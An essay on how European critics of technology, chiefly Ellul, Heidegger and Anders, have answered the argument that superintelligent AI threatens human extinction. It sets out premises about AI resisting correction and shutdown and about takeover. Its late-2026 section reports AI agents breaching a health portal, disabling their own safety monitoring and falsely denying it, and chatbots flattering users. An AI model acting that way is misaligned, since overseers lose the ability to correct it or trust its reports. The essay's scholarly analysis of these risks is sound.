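# How European critics of technology have received the argument that AI threatens human survival

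## The two traditions and the argument in dispute

Technocritique is the French name for a tradition that criticises technology as a social and moral order, not only for the harm particular machines do. Its post-war thinkers include the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul and the German philosophers Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, who held in different ways that modern technology was no longer governed by human purposes. A second group of writers, mostly in Britain and the United States, has argued since about 2000 that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their concern is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

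The two literatures developed with almost no contact. Technocritique drew on theology, phenomenology, labour history and political ecology, while the writers on existential risk drew on statistics, analytic philosophy and discussions on a few online forums. European critics, especially French ones, began to answer the existential risk argument in the 2010s. It resembled their own argument, since both sides think people may lose control of what they make. But critics who follow Ellul usually attribute that loss to institutions and habits that already exist, while Bostrom and his readers attribute it to a kind of machine that nobody has built yet.

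### Technocritique and its branches

The historian François Jarrige, a specialist in machine-breaking, gave the tradition a single name in *Technocritiques*, a history of two centuries of resistance to machines first published in 2014. According to *À vos ordres Général Ludd*, a radical-left review of the book in Contretemps, Jarrige thinks it makes no sense to criticise techniques in themselves, because they are central to human activity. He distinguishes people who regard tools as neutral and technical progress as beyond question from people who see tools as a means of power and domination. *Comment arrêter le progrès* (Mabi, 2016) gives the example of airport protesters, who may have nothing against airports but still oppose the economic and political model that a new one belongs to. A critic who takes this approach to AI asks first who builds it and what way of living it brings, and may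 have little to say about whether a machine could one day outwit its makers.

Jarrige begins around 1800. Before industry, he argues, people had nothing to resist, because a tool extended its user's hand and skill. The industrial machine took control of the work away from its operator. Textile workers, printers, tailors and others broke machines across Europe until about 1848, and Jarrige reads them as defenders of a different path, with skilled labour and small adaptable machines, rather than as enemies of invention. From 1850 to 1945 belief in progress marginalised such critics, and trade unions came to bargain over wages and hours instead of machines. After the war a few individuals continued the critique. Mabi lists Albert Camus, Georges Bernanos, Herbert Marcuse, Ellul, Ivan Illich, Heidegger, Anders and Hannah Arendt. They had no common politics. Bernanos came from Catholic monarchism,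 Marcuse was a Marxist and Heidegger had belonged to the Nazi party. Ellul, Illich and the American historian Lewis Mumford found a wide readership only in the 1970s, with the Vietnam war, nuclear and chemical accidents and the growth of the ecology movement.

Both reviewers find weaknesses in this history. Contretemps complains that Jarrige never settles whether the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811 and 1812, were fighting poverty or a technical system that denied their skill. Mabi regrets that the book calls for slower change and gentler technologies without explaining how a society would decide democratically which devices it wants. The tradition now has roughly three branches, radical, humanist and left-wing, which disagree sharply about how to make that choice. Many writers belong to two of them.

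The radical branch describes itself as anti-industrial. One of its publishers, the Encyclopédie des Nuisances, brought out Anders's main book in French in 2002, according to the notes of La Découverte's *Technocritiques* (2016), forty-six years after the German original. In Grenoble, the writers who sign as Pièces et main d'œuvre distinguish technique, meaning know-how such as making a fire or a hammer, from technology, meaning industrial machine systems such as blast furnaces. They do not object to know-how. Ellul used the word technique far more broadly, for all rational methods that aim at efficiency in any field, including but not limited to machines, and his sense is the one that recurs in the debate on AI. Pièces et main d'œuvre are best known for wrecking an official public debate on nanotechnology. The radical branch opposes such consultations because it regards them as a way of absorbing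 opposition on terms the organisers have already fixed.

Anti-industrial critics do not think public ownership would be enough. Garcia (2020) argues in *Anti-industrialisme ou anticapitalisme* that the dispossession of the last two centuries comes from a whole way of life, built on wage labour and industrial mass production. He therefore wants to supplement the usual social critique with a cultural critique of large organisations, machinery and the scientific picture of the world. This position leaves its holders politically isolated. Ricochets' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle* recounts how activists handed out their texts at the demonstrations against France's Covid health pass, where they found conspiracy theories widespread and the left almost absent.

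The humanist branch begins with the person. Roy, in *Ecological Personalism*, traces it to Bordeaux, where Bernard Charbonneau, who is still obscure, mentored the far better known Ellul in social thought. The personalists of the 1930s judged institutions by their effect on free and responsible persons, and many of them were Christians. Pièces et main d'œuvre read these authors with interest but reject the theology, arguing that atheists such as Charbonneau and George Orwell reached similar conclusions without it. Heidegger does not fit well in this branch, and Flipo (2014), in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*, tries to identify what Heidegger shares with the others. Flipo reverses a common reproach by suggesting that the moderns themselves pick one technical path among several, call it the only rational one and so make it sacred.

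Left-wing technocritique begins with labour and ownership. One example is Juan Sebastián Carbonell's *Un taylorisme augmenté*, named after Taylorism, the management method that cuts work into small, closely supervised tasks. Carbonell argues that AI degrades work more than it abolishes it. Translators, for instance, end up correcting a machine's rough translations, which is duller and more precarious than their old job. He ends by calling for a Luddite revival. Jarrige (2025), in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, welcomes the book as an antidote to the fatalism with which companies, schools and ministries adopt AI, though he would have liked more on the resistance already under way in offices and factories.

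The branches also attack each other. *La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026), written from the left, devotes a chapter to the faults of technocritique. Regnauld objects to writers whose unstated goal is a break with industrial modernity, and to those who call for a halt or moratorium on AI without challenging the capitalist order that finances it. He wants democratic control over the design of technology. Pièces et main d'œuvre dismiss such plans. They mock the left-wing planners Cédric Durand and Razmig Keucheyan as Bolsheviks who have learned nothing in a century, and sum up their programme as "soviets + Internet", a play on the old slogan promising soviets and electricity.

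Technocritique is distinct from AI ethics, the research field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use, although the two share some opponents. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same camp, either AI safety or AI ethics. Both camps work inside computer science and want better systems, whereas many technocritics doubt that the systems should exist.

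### The existential risk argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the first version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not discuss the problem of control beyond that condition.

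Bostrom took up the proviso in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined existential risk and listed a badly programmed superintelligence as an example, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. He made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its chapters follow the argument from the paths to superintelligence and the dynamics of an intelligence explosion, through what such a system would want and whether doom is the default outcome, to the control problem and the choice of values to build in.

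Meanwhile the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had arrived at a darker version. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, he founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon came to fear what he had set out to build. He explained his reasons mostly on group blogs between 2005 and 2008. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated them for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they propose an international treaty to stop the research.

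Across these stages the argument rests on five premises.

1. Machines can come to exceed human beings at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three grounds, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out: companies are openly trying to build such machines and expect to profit from them, AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of the brain. Such a machine could also think faster than people and copy itself in minutes.

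2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends, so a system could be brilliant at chemistry and persuasion while aiming at something no person would value, such as the largest possible number of paperclips. It might understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to act on it. The thesis removes the hope that a clever enough machine would become good by thinking. It concerns what is possible, though, and leaves open how probable a bad goal is.

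3. Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, a thesis that goes by the name of instrumental convergence. A chess engine guards its queen because players who keep their queens win more games. In the same way nearly every long-term aim goes better with more resources, with continued operation and with protection against anyone who would change the aim. A machine need not value its own survival to resist being switched off. It only has to be unable to finish the job afterwards.

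4. Nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals reliably. Part of the trouble lies in specifying them. Bostrom's example from 2002 is a superintelligence that receives a mathematical problem to solve and turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The other part lies in instilling them. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the system's goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction and produced creatures that crave ice cream. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and the premise is that this work lags behind the growth of ability.

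5. People would lose control of such a system and could not regain it. A machine with a wrong goal has reason to prevent its correction (premise 3) and the ability to do so (premise 1). Its makers would therefore have to succeed the first time, without the trial and error by which engineers normally learn. Some later writers do without the decisive contest and describe gradual disempowerment, a loss of control through many small delegations to AI in which no single system seizes power.

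Kraus and Collier both take the danger seriously, but they criticise the last two premises most. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, inspect the results and change the test, and that AI systems of moderate ability might help researchers to align stronger ones. Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, cheap automatic monitoring and the presence of many rival AI systems would all make a takeover harder. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that when they have acted against people the motives have been familiar, as when chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps customers.

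Yudkowsky and Soares have replies to most of this. They think an AI system capable enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods that work on systems too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first one that can. Kraus answers that they never show why the break between weak and dangerous systems should be so sharp. He seems right, which leaves the certainty in the book's title unjustified. The premises still support the conclusion that the risk is serious, and as Kraus himself says, even a small chance of extinction is arguably too much.

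### What the argument does not assume

None of the five premises requires a machine to be conscious or to bear anyone ill will. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" for an AI system as one might for the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and lays traps but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. They expect harm to come from indifference, because people occupy land and are made of matter that a system with other aims would have other uses for. The observation that machines have no inner life counts against the premises only if something without an inner life cannot plan and act effectively in the world.

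Superintelligence also differs from the singularity, a supposed moment when self-improving machines outrun human understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made that idea famous. He extrapolated exponential curves in computing to predict a date around 2045, and he welcomed the prospect because he expected people to merge with their machines and upload their minds into computers. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and the concept doesn't imply a date or human immortality. Bostrom treats emulating a human brain as one way to reach it, but he describes several others, and the premises hold even if brain emulation proves impossible.

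The confusion is understandable, because Yudkowsky's organisation was called the Singularity Institute for its first years and Kurzweil reached French critics early. The notes to Jarrige's introduction cite Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* close to works by Anders and Ellul. French writers who later treated the singularity as a myth often thought they were answering Bostrom as well.

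It is harder to say whether the argument depends on Good's intelligence explosion. Collier thinks that without a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, it doesn't follow that doom is certain or that every safeguard will fail. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her essay, denied that his arguments depend on such a leap. According to Collier, most researchers in the field expect more continuous progress and still worry. So a critic who refutes the intelligence explosion weakens the strongest version of the argument but not the more common one.

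### AI in late 2026

In September 2025, Collier noted that AI systems still struggled to carry out long-term plans. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time, up from tasks of about an hour in March 2025. The fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's cautionary tale can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics; a real proof, made with AI, came in November 2026. Agents, the systems that carry out such work on their own, have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Fortune (October 2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Information Age (November 2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's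 Medicare breach*, reported that one of the company's agents breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurer in June, with direct effects that the prime minister called minor. Two other agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI told ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These incidents lend some support to the premises about convergent means and badly instilled goals, though people did not permanently lose control in any of them. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely,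 while some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

### Four verdicts on an objection

An objection to the existential risk argument may be unsound, sound and relevant, or sound but irrelevant. The four terms below distinguish these cases, and the examples are invented.

- A blind spot is something that the existential risk argument or alignment practice needs to address and has neglected. Example: "You test each system by itself, and never the hospital that can no longer run without forty of them."
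- A misreading is an objection to a premise that the argument does not use. Example: "Nobody will ever upload a mind to a computer, so there is nothing to fear."
- A difference of value remains when both sides accept the same facts and predictions and care about different things. Example: "The machine would govern our town better than we do, and we should govern it ourselves all the same."
- An objection has been overtaken by events if it was reasonable when its author made it and later developments have removed its factual basis. Example, from 2022: "No program will ever work through an afternoon without someone to correct it."

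Critics inside the tradition have begun to make a similar distinction. Regnauld borrows from the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury a contrast between functionalist criticism, which holds that the systems do not work, and normative criticism, which appeals to justice, autonomy and the good life. He judges that part of the functionalist criticism is already outdated. No test of what a machine can do, however, will settle the normative question of whether people ought to hand it their work. Many authors mix the two kinds of criticism in one paragraph, so some of their claims can be out of date while others are unaffected.

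## 1954 to 1988: Ellul's account of technique as a force without a master

Jacques Ellul taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux and came to technology through Karl Marx. His father was often out of work, and when Ellul read Marx as a student in 1930, he thought he had found the reason. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay in The New Atlantis, says that Marx remained the main influence on his sociology, but that Ellul came to think capital was no longer the key to modern society. He described what he thought had replaced it in three books, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), *Le Système technicien* (1977) and *Le Bluff technologique* (1988). Vandenbroeck, in *Société technicienne*, notes that Ellul wrote the first between 1948 and 1950 and struggled to find a publisher. French readers largely ignored it. The novelist Aldous Huxley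 recommended it to an American research centre, and the 1964 English translation made Ellul better known in the United States than in France.

### Technique, old and new

Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, defined technique as all the methods, in any activity, that people have worked out by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time. A police filing system, a propaganda campaign and a training method for athletes count as technique as much as an assembly line does, because in each case someone has compared the ways of getting a result and kept the most efficient.

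People have always looked for better methods, and Ellul agreed that the thinking involved had not changed since Archimedes. But he argued that the place of techniques in society had changed since the eighteenth century. He compared techniques to fifty artillery shells that all explode in the same way. If forty-nine land in empty country and the fiftieth lands among a platoon of soldiers, the fiftieth has very different results.

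Before then, he thought, techniques had four limits. First, people applied them to only a few activities, such as production, war and magic, and even in these efficiency often came second. When a New England family called its neighbours to a "bee", a day of shared work, the work was little more than a pretext for company. Second, people had few tools and made up for the lack with skill. Third, methods stayed local and changed slowly, and craftsmen varied them for pleasure, so Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried at least nine forms of the same great sword. Fourth, a person could opt out. Even in the Roman Empire a man could withdraw to the country or live as a hermit, and the law could do little about it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword to the English edition, remarked that Ellul used historical evidence sparingly. That is a weakness here, because Ellul supports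 a claim about most of recorded history with only a handful of examples.

*Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that Ellul attributed the change to five conditions that happened to coincide around 1800: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reorganise, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Ellul did not think the change had been inevitable, whereas Heidegger saw modern technology as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years long.

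### The six characteristics

Ellul attributed six main characteristics to modern technique. All six can be illustrated by a hypothetical firm in Nantes that sells payroll software and employs forty programmers. Its two main rivals start using AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, and begin to release updates every week instead of every month.

Automatism is the claim that once people have measured the available methods, they have nothing left to choose. Ellul wrote that nobody decides whether four is more than three, and an engineer who knows which process yields more is in the same position. The directors in Nantes compare the cost of a new feature with and without agents, and quickly reach a decision. One of them thinks the programmers enjoy their work, but has no figure for that to weigh against the costs. A firm that knowingly kept the slower method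 and prospered would count against the claim. Ellul made such cases hard to find, because he treated even a decision to accept lower output for steadier production as a search for efficiency. He did make one testable prediction, that automatism would crush capitalism, because capitalists sometimes bought patents and left the machines unused to protect their investments. Seventy years later, private companies build the leading AI systems, and the search for profit seems to speed up the adoption of efficient methods more than it obstructs it.

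Ellul's two laws of self-augmentation are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to grow geometrically. It grows because each new method can combine with many others, and because methods create problems that only further methods can solve. Kitchen waste-disposal units, for example, pollute rivers, and engineers must then put oxygen back into the water. In Nantes the agents soon write more code than forty people can read, so the firm buys a second AI system to review the first one's work and a third to track the cost of both. Ellul thought individuals mattered little to this growth, and pointed out that by 1939 researchers in five countries had made almost equal progress towards splitting the atom for use. A slowdown across all fields lasting for decades would refute him, but the end of a single technique wouldn't, since he allowed that any one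 technique may reach a limit.

Monism means that techniques form a whole, so people cannot keep the good effects and refuse the bad ones. Ellul rejected the common view that only the use of a technique matters. He wrote that a driver who kills a neighbour with a car has committed a crime, not found another use for the car, since a technique is already a way of using something. This fits AI agents rather well, because an agent that can find a security flaw in the Nantes firm's code for the firm to repair can find the same flaw for a thief.

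Ellul called the atomic bomb a necessary stage on the way to nuclear power, and thought that whoever had it would be led to use it. He summed up the principle with a remark the politician Jacques Soustelle had made in 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Yet Canada and Japan later ran nuclear power stations without building bombs, although they drew on what the bomb-makers had learned. After 1945, no government used a nuclear weapon in war in Ellul's lifetime. People separated one use from another, which would be impossible if monism were right.

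Ellul used the textile industry to illustrate the necessary linking of techniques. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so spinners needed a machine to keep up with them. The spinning machine then produced more yarn than the weavers could handle, so an inventor built the power loom. Factories needed banks, railways and cities, and the cities needed planners, mass entertainment and a strong state. Similarly, the agents in Nantes need access to customers' records, so the firm sets up a permissions system. Its insurer asks for logs, and the local university replaces a programming course with one on supervising agents.

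Showing that one technique created a need for another doesn't prove that the second had to come. Ellul himself reported a case where it didn't. UNESCO's investigators found that poorer countries adopted industrial procedures easily, while methods for controlling the social consequences developed slowly and with difficulty. People apparently supply what raises output sooner than what protects them. The existential risk argument relies on a similar claim, that work on alignment lags behind the growth of AI's abilities.

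Universalism has a geographical and a qualitative side. Ellul thought all countries were following the same path, with France thirty years behind the United States and China perhaps eighty, and that technique was spreading into every activity from work to art and religion. The Nantes firm has a competitor in Brazil that uses the same agents, and the Nantes managers soon use them to screen job applicants and write letters of condolence. Communities that keep their own rules and last would count against Ellul. The Amish of North America, for example, decide together which devices to admit. Ellul dismissed artisans and small farmers as residues without a future, and a defender might say the same of the Amish, who depend on trade with the society around them. But a residue should shrink, and the number of Amish has grown many times over since he wrote.

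The last characteristic is autonomy. Ellul claimed that technique now shapes economics, politics and morality, which no longer steer it. He thought that when a method and a purpose conflict, people generally change the purpose. The founders in Nantes wanted software that a payroll clerk could learn in an afternoon. But the agents do best on features that an automatic test can check, and no such test checks whether a clerk has understood the software. Within two years, the firm's idea of good software has changed.

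The history of computing offers evidence against the autonomy of technique. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, thinks Ellul plays down the part of governments and companies. The Allied armies' need for artillery calculations drove the development of the early computer, and the American Defense Department later set up the network that became the internet. Ellul had already answered such objections by arguing that a state achieves nothing if it intervenes for moral or sentimental reasons, and that if it intervenes for reasons of political technique, two techniques have simply combined. No observation could refute this argument. Ellul's larger conclusion depends mostly on autonomy, the characteristic he did least to test.

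### What Ellul wrote about computers

Ellul paid close attention to office machines. The English edition of 1964 mentions a tabulator that added and printed 45,000 numbers an hour, against 1,500 for a trained employee, and a calculating machine of 1960 that performed 40,000 operations a second. He expected automation to leave workers only watching and repairing machines, with no more part in the work than a boxer's manager has in the fight. He also expected engineers to remove people wherever they could because people make mistakes. He wrote only briefly about machine intelligence, but he predicted that with the "electronic brain" machines would soon attain "an intellectual power of which man is incapable". That prediction does not support critics who think no machine could surpass a human mind.

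Ellul argued that machines were limited in part by their narrowness, since the better an instrument suits one operation, the less useful it is for any other. His example was a machine 28 metres long that made cylinder heads for aircraft engines at a single stroke and became worthless as soon as the design changed. This argument is now out of date, since a single AI model can write software, translate a contract and plan a journey. Elsewhere in the same book, Ellul came closer to describing today's AI when he said that the perfect technique would be the most adaptable one.

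Another limit was the system's dependence on people. In *The Technological System*, the English version of his 1977 book, Ellul (1980) described a new kind of factory, in which one continuous line of giant machines had replaced separate workshops. Such a factory could not run without computers, because information had to reach every stage at once. He compared it to a nervous system but warned that the structure was "not alive in any way". It still needed people who were trained, attentive and responsible, and who would not sabotage it or go on strike. In a section on the absence of feedback, Ellul argued that the technical system doesn't correct its own errors at their source. When a process causes pollution, for instance, people keep the process and add another technique to deal with the pollution. AI agents that test and repair their own code correct errors only within the task somebody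 gave them.

Ellul grew more pessimistic about computers as he aged. According to Vandenbroeck, in 1982 he still saw hope in a socialist revolution that would direct the positive possibilities of modern techniques towards human freedom. Six years later, in *Le Bluff technologique*, he wrote that the game was lost and that computing had strengthened the system so much that humans could no longer direct it. The bluff of the title is the way people talk about technology, above all the promise that the next device will solve the problems the last one caused.

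### An end nobody chose, and no agent to switch off

The misaligned AI agent that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe pursues a goal its makers did not intend, gathers resources and resists correction. Ellul's society outwardly resembles this agent. The pursuit of efficiency spreads from one field to the next and displaces other aims, and attempts to redirect the process fail. In Nantes, the directors had a good reason for each step, but the result was software that clerks can't understand, which nobody wanted.

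A misaligned agent plans, whereas Ellul wrote that technique has no goal and develops "in a purely causal way", each stage out of the one before. He wasn't quite consistent, because he also wrote that every technical means has a built-in purpose that overrides the user's. The closest comparison is probably natural selection, in which variants spread by outcompeting the rest. There is no goal to correct or machine to unplug. If the Nantes firm deletes its agents, its rivals still have theirs, and it loses its customers by the end of the year.

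So alignment in the usual sense could succeed completely and leave Ellul's problem unchanged, since every agent in the example does what its owner asks. Any safety work that tests one system at a time misses this problem. The newer idea of gradual disempowerment comes close to addressing it, and Heystee goes further and says that control is already gone. But Ellul's theory refutes none of the five premises of the existential risk argument. Undirected rivalry between firms is, if anything, a reason to expect that someone will build a dangerous agent. Ellul himself expected an orderly, comfortable and closely supervised society rather than extinction, and wrote that he did not mean to show that technique would end in disaster.

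Bernard Charbonneau, Ellul's mentor in Bordeaux, argued in *Le Système et le Chaos* (1973) that endless growth on a finite planet leads towards chaos, and that people will accept total organisation to escape it, losing their freedom as a result. Anyone who wants strict worldwide controls to prevent an AI catastrophe faces the same dilemma.

### Determinism, and an abstraction treated as an actor

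Critics objected to Ellul's theory even before the English translation appeared. In 1962 he sent a summary to a conference in Santa Barbara, where the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul had made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. The New Atlantis collects many later complaints. The historian Christopher Lasch called the theory technological determinism. The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought Ellul used technology to explain everything without explaining technology itself, and a sociologist found the thesis unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, wants people to give up "Technology" with a capital letter and study what particular technologies do. These critics charge that Ellul leaves people no freedom and, separately, that he treats a word for millions of separate actions as though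 it were somebody acting.

Ellul answered the charge about freedom in his foreword to the American edition. He wrote that he was describing large social trends, at a level where individual decisions do not show, and that he was offering a probability. He could be proved wrong by a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the danger and decided to change course. The trends would become inevitable only if people gave up. This shows that he didn't believe in fate, but it fits badly with the body of the book, where he describes human beings as helpless before a power they do not control. He also states in the foreword that an individual's acts and ideas do not at present influence social mechanisms. If so, it is hard to see how the awakening he hoped for could begin.

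Ellul's interpreters defend him in two ways. Some read the sociology together with his theology, since he said in 1970 that each of his sociological studies had a biblical or theological counterpart, and the counterparts are about freedom and hope. He didn't mention this in *The Technological Society*, so most readers could not have known. Others, among them his translator John Wilkinson and the scholar Katherine Temple, think he exaggerated on purpose to show where society would end up if nothing changed. The New Atlantis is partly sympathetic to this reading, but finds it unclear in places whether Ellul is describing or extrapolating, and suggests that this may be the book's worst weakness. This second defence also creates a problem for those who now apply Ellul to AI, because if the book describes where society is heading, it can't be evidence that society has already got there.

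Heystee concedes that Ellul constantly writes as if technique, an abstraction, did things, but replies that Ellul never meant that it existed apart from the people and machines that carry it out. Heystee rewrites many of Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects, but admits that this becomes difficult with those about autonomy. An essay on Ellul from Autonomies (2023) makes the point with a saying of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that the inevitable comes to pass through effort. In the essay's account, people build and run the system, but they do so from inside it and can imagine no other kind of effort. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, instead accepts the abstraction and uses the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue that technology really is a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings.

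Heystee's approach seems better. People make every decision in the Nantes example, and it still ends with software that nobody wanted, so Ellul's main observation doesn't need an abstract actor. But without one, the observation is no longer a law. The directors adopt the agents because they fear losing customers. Governments have sometimes removed that kind of fear by binding all competitors to the same rule, as with working hours and lead in petrol. Ellul would have answered that a government needs inspectors, records and surveillance to enforce such a rule, and that these are techniques too. He made the same argument about soil conservation, which he thought would succeed only if the state told farmers what they could grow and where.

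## 1946 to 1980: Heidegger and Anders on technology and the end of humanity

Ellul did not expect technique to end in extinction, but two German philosophers writing in the same decades considered that possibility and disagreed about how much it mattered. Martin Heidegger thought the hydrogen bomb was a smaller danger than the way of seeing the world that had made it possible. Günther Anders, who had studied with Heidegger, accepted much of his account of technology but did not share his calm about the bomb, and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) drew on Heidegger, Anders and Hannah Arendt, another of Heidegger's students, to criticise existential risk researchers.

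### Enframing

Heidegger's best-known text on technology, the 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*, starts from the ordinary definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. Heidegger thought this definition correct but shallow, because it doesn't explain why modern people build the particular things they do. He looked for the explanation in how the world appears to them before they build anything.

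Heidegger's example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joins the two banks and leaves the river alone. To design a hydroelectric plant, engineers have to see the river as a supply of water power, and once the plant is built, other people tend to see it that way too. Heidegger called this enframing (*Gestell*), the modern way of seeing everything, including people, as stock to order and use. He called the stock the standing reserve. An airliner on a runway is an extreme case, because every part of it serves take-off and it means little apart from the transport system.

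Heidegger thought that things appear to people differently in each age and that nobody chooses how, so nobody can argue people out of enframing as they could an opinion. Hecker borrows an illustration from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus: the Greeks saw other people as poets, statesmen and heroes, Christians saw them as saints and sinners, and people now see everything, themselves included, as resources. Heidegger noticed that his contemporaries already spoke of human resources and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He feared that people would forget they had ever seen things otherwise, and would end up as stock themselves while believing they were in charge.

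### Why Heidegger ranked the bomb second

In a 1946 lecture on the poet Rilke, Heidegger worried more about the peaceful uses of technology than the violent ones. He wrote that the threat to human nature lay in the belief that people could make life tolerable and happy for everyone by releasing and storing the energies of nature. Later he warned of a technological attack on human nature "compared with which the explosion of the hydrogen bomb means little". If engineers had made fusion power cheap and safe by 1970, and every government had dismantled its nuclear weapons, most people would have called it a success. On his view, that success would have given them even less reason to question whether a river should be seen as a power supply.

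He also thought that fear of the bomb would strengthen enframing. The more technology threatens to escape control, the harder people try to master it by measuring and managing more of the world. Heidegger included predictions of catastrophe among these efforts and called them "merely technological behaviour". He recommended releasement (*Gelassenheit*), which means continuing to use machines while staying open to other ways of thinking. He did not believe that any group of people could slow or direct the atomic age, and he told an interviewer that only a god could save us.

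Heidegger's ranking of enframing as worse than extinction has a serious flaw. Hecker points out that extinction would also end any chance of the change Heidegger hoped for. As long as people survive, a society that has forgotten how to see a river might learn again, even five hundred years from now. By Heidegger's own standard, then, extinction is the worse outcome unless enframing can become permanent, which he never showed.

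Heidegger's indifference to degrees of harm was worse in 1949, when he described mechanised agriculture as essentially the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Hecker suggests he meant only that both depend on the same way of seeing. Jürgen Habermas objected that Heidegger's view makes even the extermination of the Jews seem one event among many. Heidegger had been a member of the Nazi party, which makes the remark hard to excuse as a point about essences.

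More recently, Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, thinks that technology as Heidegger understood it still has a promising future as well as a dangerous one. But Heidegger's disagreement with Bostrom remains even if alignment succeeds. Most writers on existential risk would consider a superintelligence that did exactly what people asked, cured their diseases and managed their rivers close to the best outcome. Heidegger might have thought it close to the worst, because nobody would have a practical reason left to see the world in any way other than the technological one. Both sides could agree on every prediction here, so their disagreement is about values.

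### Anders on shame, the gap and blindness to apocalypse

Anders wrote his dissertation under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to consciousness. He fled Germany in 1933 and spent fourteen years in the United States before settling in Vienna. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of the Human), appeared in two volumes, in 1956 and 1980. Against the Current (2026) describes the first volume as four seemingly unrelated essays, on shame, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot* and on nuclear weapons. All four are about people who can't keep up with what they have made.

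Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for the embarrassment people feel beside their own machines. People are born, whereas engineers design machines for a purpose and owners can replace any part that fails. In a passage quoted by the blog Desperado Philosophy, Anders describes someone in this state as despising himself "in the same way that things would despise him if they could". He thought the shame was especially sharp when a person faced a computing machine for the first time. He also retold the myth of Icarus, who flew too near the sun on wings his father had made. In Anders's version, the wings could conquer the skies if they could drop Icarus as ballast.

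Anders's Promethean gap is the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel responsible for. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* quotes his description of it as the difference "between our action and our imagination". Schraube, in *Torturing Things*, explains that for Anders, feeling, perception and even language have fairly narrow limits compared with the human ability to create new things. In the 1980 volume, Anders gave the example of computers that produce more data in one second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours.

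Anders thought that with nuclear weapons, the gap between what people can do and what they can grasp becomes blindness to apocalypse. Someone who can mourn one neighbour can't mourn a hundred thousand strangers a hundred thousand times as much, and to most people the death of everyone is only a phrase. He blamed this limit rather than stupidity or a lack of information. According to Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, he thought people needed new spiritual exercises, like those of St Ignatius of Loyola, to train them to grasp what they could now do.

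This explains public indifference better than most writers on existential risk have. Bostrom complained in 2013 that an academic database held far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction, and suggested that this was partly because psychological factors made it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity. Anders had described such a factor in 1956. He would have recognised it in an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and still saves for retirement as usual. He would also have doubted that a more exact number would help, because the researcher already has a number and cannot feel what it means.

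### The general and the computing machine

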